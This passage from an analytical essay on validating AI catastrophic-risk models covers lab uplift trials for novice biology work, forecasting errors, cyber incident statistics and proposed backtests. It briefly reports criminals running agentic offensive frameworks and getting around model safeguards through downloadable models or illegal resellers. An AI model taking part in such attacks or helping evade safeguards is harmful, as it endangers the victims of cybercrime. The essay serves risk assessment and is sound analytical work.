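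The results differ partly because nobody in Zhang and colleagues' study had to handle living cells. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and careful handling look like. AI also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task, and novices had no way to recognize these errors.

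Inexperience with AI may also have mattered. Two-fifths of the laboratory participants who had access to AI never uploaded a picture to it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI working alone often scored higher than novices using it. However, the laboratory participants who used AI most were no more successful with cell culture than the rest, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

### How much one trial can validate

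A trial like this can check one factor in a risk model, the chance that a particular kind of person completes particular steps with the AI available at the time. It doesn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, how often they would try, or how many people would die.

Even for that one factor, the laboratory trial covered only part of the route to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also split the work into tasks and simplified some, so finishing all three is easier than building a virus from start to finish. Other features of the trial made success less likely than it might be for a real attacker. The sessions add up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could spend much longer. Someone with laboratory training might also get more out of AI, because they could recognise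 a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told respondents the result and asked again about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed, perhaps partly because respondents had seen one another's forecasts and wished to conform.

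The respondents also estimated the outbreak risk under different hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer AI. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and only 5% of those without it succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the estimated risk, which makes sense if most of the obstacles to an attack lie outside the laboratory. These answers link a measurable quantity to a risk estimate before the measurement is made, which is rare in risk modeling, although the link is still only a judgment.

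Repeating the trial would also test whether forecasters have overcorrected. After learning that 5.2% succeeded with AI in 2025, the respondents predicted a median of 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These increases are small given that AI has been improving faster than most forecasters expected.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

So far, AI has gained the abilities tested earlier, and helped novices in the laboratory less, than forecasters expected. It is too early to treat either tendency as a rule.

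The pattern of early arrivals partly reflects when the forecasts were checked. If AI gains a capability by 2026 that was forecast for 2031, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that such a forecast was too fast until 2031. The first errors to appear will therefore always be forecasts that were too slow. Williams and colleagues asked about thirteen AI capabilities, and by July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute considered one of them achieved and another probably achieved. The other eleven could still have arrived later than forecast. Even so, an error of more than five years is large for a survey only months old, and AISI's revisions were in the same direction.

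The evidence that forecasters overestimate uplift comes from one trial with few successes, and the forecasting errors in it had different effects. The planners thought cell culture would be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without AI succeeded. A biological risk model that treated this skill as a strong barrier would have set its baseline too low and allowed for too much uplift from AI, since a 55% success rate can't double.

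The shortfall may be smaller for hacking. Someone still has to do laboratory work by hand, however good the advice, but an AI system can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so the user's lack of skill should matter less. The laboratory result is therefore weak grounds for lowering SaferAI's or GovAI's estimates of uplift.

Errors about when an AI ability will arrive and about its uplift can cancel out in a risk estimate for a particular year. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will have some ability by 2028 and thinks it would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. The expected addition is 0.24 points. If the ability has already arrived but adds only 0.24 points, the expert's total is correct even though both inputs were wrong. A benchmark score is enough to reveal the error about the date, but finding the error about uplift takes a trial lasting months.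 Correcting only the date would make the estimate five times too high.

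## Whether any estimate has been checked against real incidents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of any of the five models' final estimates with the harm attackers went on to cause. Forecasts of AI capability and uplift are inputs to a risk model, so checking them does not validate its final estimate. SaferAI wrote in 2026 that it had not yet validated its models against incident data, called this step essential, and asked for help from anyone with access to such data. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues wrote that AI risk modeling lacked retrospective validation, their term for backtesting. As of early December there was no sign of a later backtest by SaferAI, GovAI, an insurer or a university group.

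Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with flooding, where actuaries can check their models against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and few people have documented the near misses. Nobody can show that a model is valid without testing it, and the events that would test these models are the ones they are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues respond that a risk model only has to give decision-makers enough information to choose reasonably, not predict the future perfectly. Someone still has to check whether a model meets that lower standard.

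Murray and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a forecast of real risk levels in the coming years. That warning is fair for a first attempt, but it also means that no outcome can show the nine models to be wrong until someone turns them into forecasts.

The nearest thing to a backtest is Halstead and Righetti's comparison of their panel's baseline estimates with the history of computer worms. The panel's estimates of total yearly damage were about ten times too high. The comparison covered only the baseline, and the history includes few major worms. Halstead and Righetti put the chance of a worm causing at least $1 billion of damage at around 13% a year, because there were two between 2009 and 2025. But both worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017, within months of the Shadow Brokers leaking the stolen American government exploits that both used. Counting years with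 a major worm, rather than individual worms, gives one year in 17, so the same record also supports a baseline of about 6%, roughly half of theirs.

### Why incident records are hard to use

Modelers would like to know how many attacks fail as well as how many succeed, but criminals publish very little, mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report a break-in they never noticed. In the CSI/FBI survey, a regular American survey of computer crime that Halstead and Righetti cite, 20% of organisations admitted that they did not report every intrusion to law enforcement.

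SaferAI's ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year. If official records showed 64, the estimate might be double the true number, or victims might have reported only half of the attacks. Changes in reporting can also look like uplift. If victims report 30% of attacks one year and 60% the next, the recorded number doubles even if the actual number stays the same.

Damage is harder still to establish. Halstead and Righetti examined a dataset of 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. He took many of the figures from news sites and company blogs, and chose the higher one when sources disagreed, partly because he wanted to show that even high estimates make cyber risk smaller than many people argue. The disagreements are large:

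| Worm | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa | Over $80 million, in the perpetrator's plea agreement | Over $1 billion, in a source for the dataset |
| SoBig | $500 million | $30 billion, in the same congressional hearing |
| WannaCry | About $1 billion, Halstead and Righetti's estimate | $8 billion, attributed to the insurance firm Cyence |

Another source attributes a $4 billion figure for WannaCry to Cyence as well. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original calculation for either number.

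Many of the largest pre-2005 figures come from mi2g, a security company that used a secret model and, according to its critics, had a financial interest in large numbers. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while the CSI/FBI survey found 1.6-fold growth. If damage had grown from mi2g's 1999 figure at the survey's rate, it would have been $4 billion in 2003 instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the pre-2005 estimates were at least ten times too high.

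mi2g's errors pose a problem for SaferAI's preference for relative claims. The errors evidently changed from year to year, so they would not cancel out of a ratio, and nobody could use records like these to check a prediction that AI will triple the damage.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, who published no calculation. In 2023, Crosignani and colleagues found that eight large companies had reported $1.8 billion in direct costs, and calculated that those companies' customers had lost another $7.3 billion in profits. Halstead and Righetti think the $9.1 billion total may be too high because rival firms probably gained some of the lost sales. It may also be too low because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, where 75% of the infections occurred.

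GovAI's panel estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage. By Crosignani and colleagues' total, a past worm reached that threshold if the damage is measured in 2023 dollars ($11.3 billion) but not in 2017 dollars ($9.1 billion).

Even a perfect record of damage would seldom show what AI contributed. An investigator can examine the traces left on a victim's network, but usually can't tell whether the intruder wrote the malicious code alone or asked an AI system for it. As criminals adopt AI, modelers also lose the comparison with attackers who don't use it. SaferAI compiled its baseline largely from pre-2024 data. Suppose ransomware losses in 2026 turn out to be 60% higher than in 2023. The records would not show how much of that increase was due to AI, because that depends on how losses would have grown without it. If they would have stayed level, AI accounts for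 the whole increase. If they would have grown by 15% a year, they would have risen by 52% anyway, and AI added only about 5% to the total.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on 3 November 2026. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, and the Linux kernel team alone had patched over a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

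Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that developers originally built for authorised security testing and that lets AI agents carry out attacks. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that these tools made attacks faster, cheaper, larger in scale and more persistent. It also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

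In SaferAI's formula, this is evidence mainly about attempts per actor, and perhaps about the number of actors, since cheaper attacks may draw in more criminals. In the models' own results, however, attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts had reasoned that more frequent attacks would attract the police, and that criminals lacked the infrastructure to launch them. The NCSC's account suggests that they may have underestimated this factor, although the agency gave no figure for "a marked rise" and did not separate an increase in attacks per criminal from an increase in the number of criminals.

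The NCSC also said that criminals were running the frameworks on cheap downloadable AI models or buying access from illegal resellers. This gives some support to SaferAI's assumption that attackers can get around safeguards, at least for AI below the very best. For GovAI's worm model, which depends on AI giving lone hackers an ability they didn't have before, the NCSC's statement is weak evidence that little has changed.

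Japan has published counts of real incidents. Businesses there must report serious leaks of personal data to the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which summarises recent cases of unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
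| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's. Businesses had filed 1,256 such reports in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the October rate was about 15 times the average for that year. The leaks may also have become larger. Among reports that gave a size, 3.5% of those in early October involved over a million people, compared with 1.7% from April to September. But nearly a quarter of the October reports gave no size.

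A count of successful break-ins corresponds to the product of three of SaferAI's four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the chance of success. A fivefold rise could mean five times as many criminals, five times as many attempts by the same criminals, or some mixture, and the table can't show which.

A fivefold rise in reports also doesn't necessarily mean a fivefold rise in break-ins. The regulator counts a leak in the month when it receives the first report, not when the attack happened, and businesses must report possible leaks as well as confirmed ones. Alarming news alone may therefore produce more reports. When a company has outsourced its data processing, both the company and its contractor may report the same event, so one break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. Such cases may be common, since a Nippon.com article from December is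 headlined *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). However, the figures leave out finance, telecommunications and government bodies, so the true number of leaks is higher.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table classifies leaks only by how many people they affected. It's hard to think of another cause that would act so suddenly, and the timing fits the NCSC's account. AI therefore probably explains part of the surge, but how much is unknown.

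The British and Japanese evidence does not include the cost of the attacks, so it cannot confirm a damage estimate. If gangs used AI to attack five times as many companies, but the average loss fell by 80% because the additional victims were small, total damage would not change. SaferAI's figures also apply to narrow scenarios, such as ransomware gangs that enter through a flaw in a web application, whereas the Japanese count covers all unauthorised access.

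### A forecast for 2026

GovAI's survey is unusual in giving probabilities for a particular year. Its median superforecaster estimated about a 5% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress, and a 15% chance if AI could help lone hackers write elite exploits.

The British and Japanese reports from the autumn concern break-ins and leaked data, not a worm on that scale. A firm estimate of the damage done in 2026 may take years, since Crosignani and colleagues published theirs for NotPetya six years after the attack.

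A more basic difficulty is that neither forecast matches the conditions of 2026. The higher figure assumed that AI would have this ability by the end of 2025, but Halstead and Righetti, writing in 2026, thought it still did not. The lower figure assumed that AI would stop improving, but it improved a great deal. Nobody gave a probability for the situation in between, so a strict scorer would have to set both forecasts aside regardless of what happened that year.

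### How little a quiet year shows

Suppose, though, that the conditions had been clear and one model gave a 5% chance of a disaster each year while another gave 15%. A year without a disaster has a probability of 95% under the first model and 85% under the second, so it favours the lower estimate by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1. Someone who began the year thinking the two models equally likely to be correct would end it about 53% confident in the lower one.

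Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.12 again, if the years are independent. To favour the lower estimate by ten to one, the number of quiet years *n* has to satisfy

*(0.95 / 0.85)ⁿ ≥ 10*

which gives *n* = 21. For the two median forecasts in the biology survey, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, the same calculation gives about 190 years.

Even if the lower estimate of 5% a year is right, the chance of 21 years in a row without a disaster is only 34%, so the wait may never end. A disaster would favour the 15% model by three to one, cancelling the evidence from about ten years without one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI and computer security would change so much over 21 years that the later years would provide almost no evidence about an estimate made for 2026.

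Researchers could collect evidence faster by testing many forecasts at once. If one set of models gave each of 21 unrelated kinds of disaster a 5% chance and another set gave each 15%, one year would provide as much evidence as 21 years of watching a single kind. But AI-assisted disasters are related, because one new AI system could make many of them more likely. Researchers could also test forecasts of smaller events, since GovAI's panel gave probabilities for lower damage totals too. Its median superforecaster put a 35% chance on worms causing between $100 million and $1 billion of damage in 2026 without further AI progress. Such forecasts would soon build up a track record, though accuracy about less damaging worms doesn't guarantee accuracy about far more damaging ones.

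### A test that a model could fail

Ransomware attacks on small companies are frequent enough that estimates of them could be tested within a year or two. Insurance claims are probably the best source of data, because a company has to report an attack to be paid, the insurer usually investigates how the intruder got in, and the insurer knows how many companies it covers.

SaferAI's scenario involves companies with 75 to 250 employees and $10–50 million in revenue. At its specialists' median estimates for AI that saturates the benchmarks, 30 gangs would each make 400 attempts a year. If the success rate stayed at 6.4%, successful attacks would rise from a baseline of 128 a year to 768. A group of insurers that covered a quarter of all such companies would expect about 32 claims a year at the baseline and 192 at the higher level. Chance would typically move these numbers by about 6 and 14,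 so the insurers could tell the two predictions apart even if they missed half of the attacks.

A small insurer could not do this alone. If it covered 1% of the companies, it would expect about one claim a year at the baseline rate and eight at the higher rate, too few for it to learn much about rates in between. SaferAI would have to persuade several insurers to pool their records or widen its scenario.

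A rise in claims would still not show that AI had caused it. SaferAI's models offer a more useful prediction, since they imply that AI greatly increases successful ransomware attacks on small companies but only modestly increases those on large ones. Suppose insurers normally receive 100 claims from small companies and 20 from large ones, a ratio of 5. If AI tripled the first number and raised the second by a fifth, insurers would receive 300 and 24, a ratio of 12.5. A general crime wave that doubled both numbers, or a change in reporting habits that affected both groups equally, would leave the ratio at 5. The ratio can therefore partly substitute for the missing no-AI comparison. However, it could also shift for other reasons, for instance if large companies improved their defences faster, and the prediction for large companies comes from simulated experts whose answers were partly a statistical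 artifact.

A fair test for 2027 could work like this:

1. Before the year begins, SaferAI publishes the exact version of its model, the benchmark scores it has entered, and a 90% range for both the number of claims and the ratio.
2. SaferAI and the insurers agree which claims count: companies of the right size, an intruder who entered through a flaw in a public web application, and data both stolen and encrypted. They also agree on a range for the share of attacks that the insurers will miss.
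3. Someone with no stake in the result counts the claims.
4. The model fails if the results fall outside its ranges two years running, or if a simple forecast that next year will resemble this year predicts them better.

The rule allows for one miss because even a perfect model's 90% range would miss the actual count about one year in ten. The comparison with a simple forecast is meant to discourage vague ranges. A range of 10 to 10,000 attacks would almost never be wrong, but it would score badly under any rule that rewards precision.

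Damage estimates would need a separate test against the amounts paid, since a model that predicts the number of attacks correctly could still be wrong about the cost of each one. Insurers know what they paid, but not the losses their policies exclude.

The modelers could get an answer sooner by testing the model on 2024 and 2025, since most of the baseline data are older than that. But hindsight could bias the test, because specialists already know roughly what happened in those years, and a language model acting as a simulated expert may have been trained on accounts of them. Recording a prediction before the events avoids both problems. It is also affordable, as SaferAI reports that its human panel cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

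### Checks that need no incidents

Until someone runs such a test, modelers can check how much their results depend on the inputs. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought two such checks were promising. In a sensitivity analysis, modelers vary one input to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. In a stability analysis, they use estimates from different experts to see whether the same factors remain the most important.

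SaferAI's models calculate total risk by multiplying four factors, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the total by 10%. However, some factors could be more uncertain than others. Murray and colleagues tested this with a sensitivity analysis, calculating how much the distribution of total risk would change if they knew one factor's true value. They found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on just one, such as the number of gangs, would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

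Stable results give some confidence in how a model ranks factors, but not in the size of its estimates. In the invented example of the 20 gangs, AI multiplied two factors by 1.5 and the other two by 1.2, so damage rose by a factor of 3.24. If a second panel expected multipliers of 2.25 and 1.44 instead, each factor's share of the increase would be the same, but damage would rise by a factor of 10.5. The two panels would pass a stability check perfectly even though their totals differed by a factor of more than three. Jackson and colleagues accept that these properties don't guarantee an accurate model.

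They consider it more practical to keep a register of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and the modelers' confidence in it. Maintainers would watch incident databases, intelligence reports and AI companies' usage logs for signs that an assumption no longer holds. Evidence like the NCSC's November statement should prompt them to reopen SaferAI's estimates of attempts per attacker. A register can't show that the remaining assumptions are right, and it needs someone with access to the logs and time to revise the model. But maintainers can use evidence such as "a marked rise", which is too vague for a backtest.
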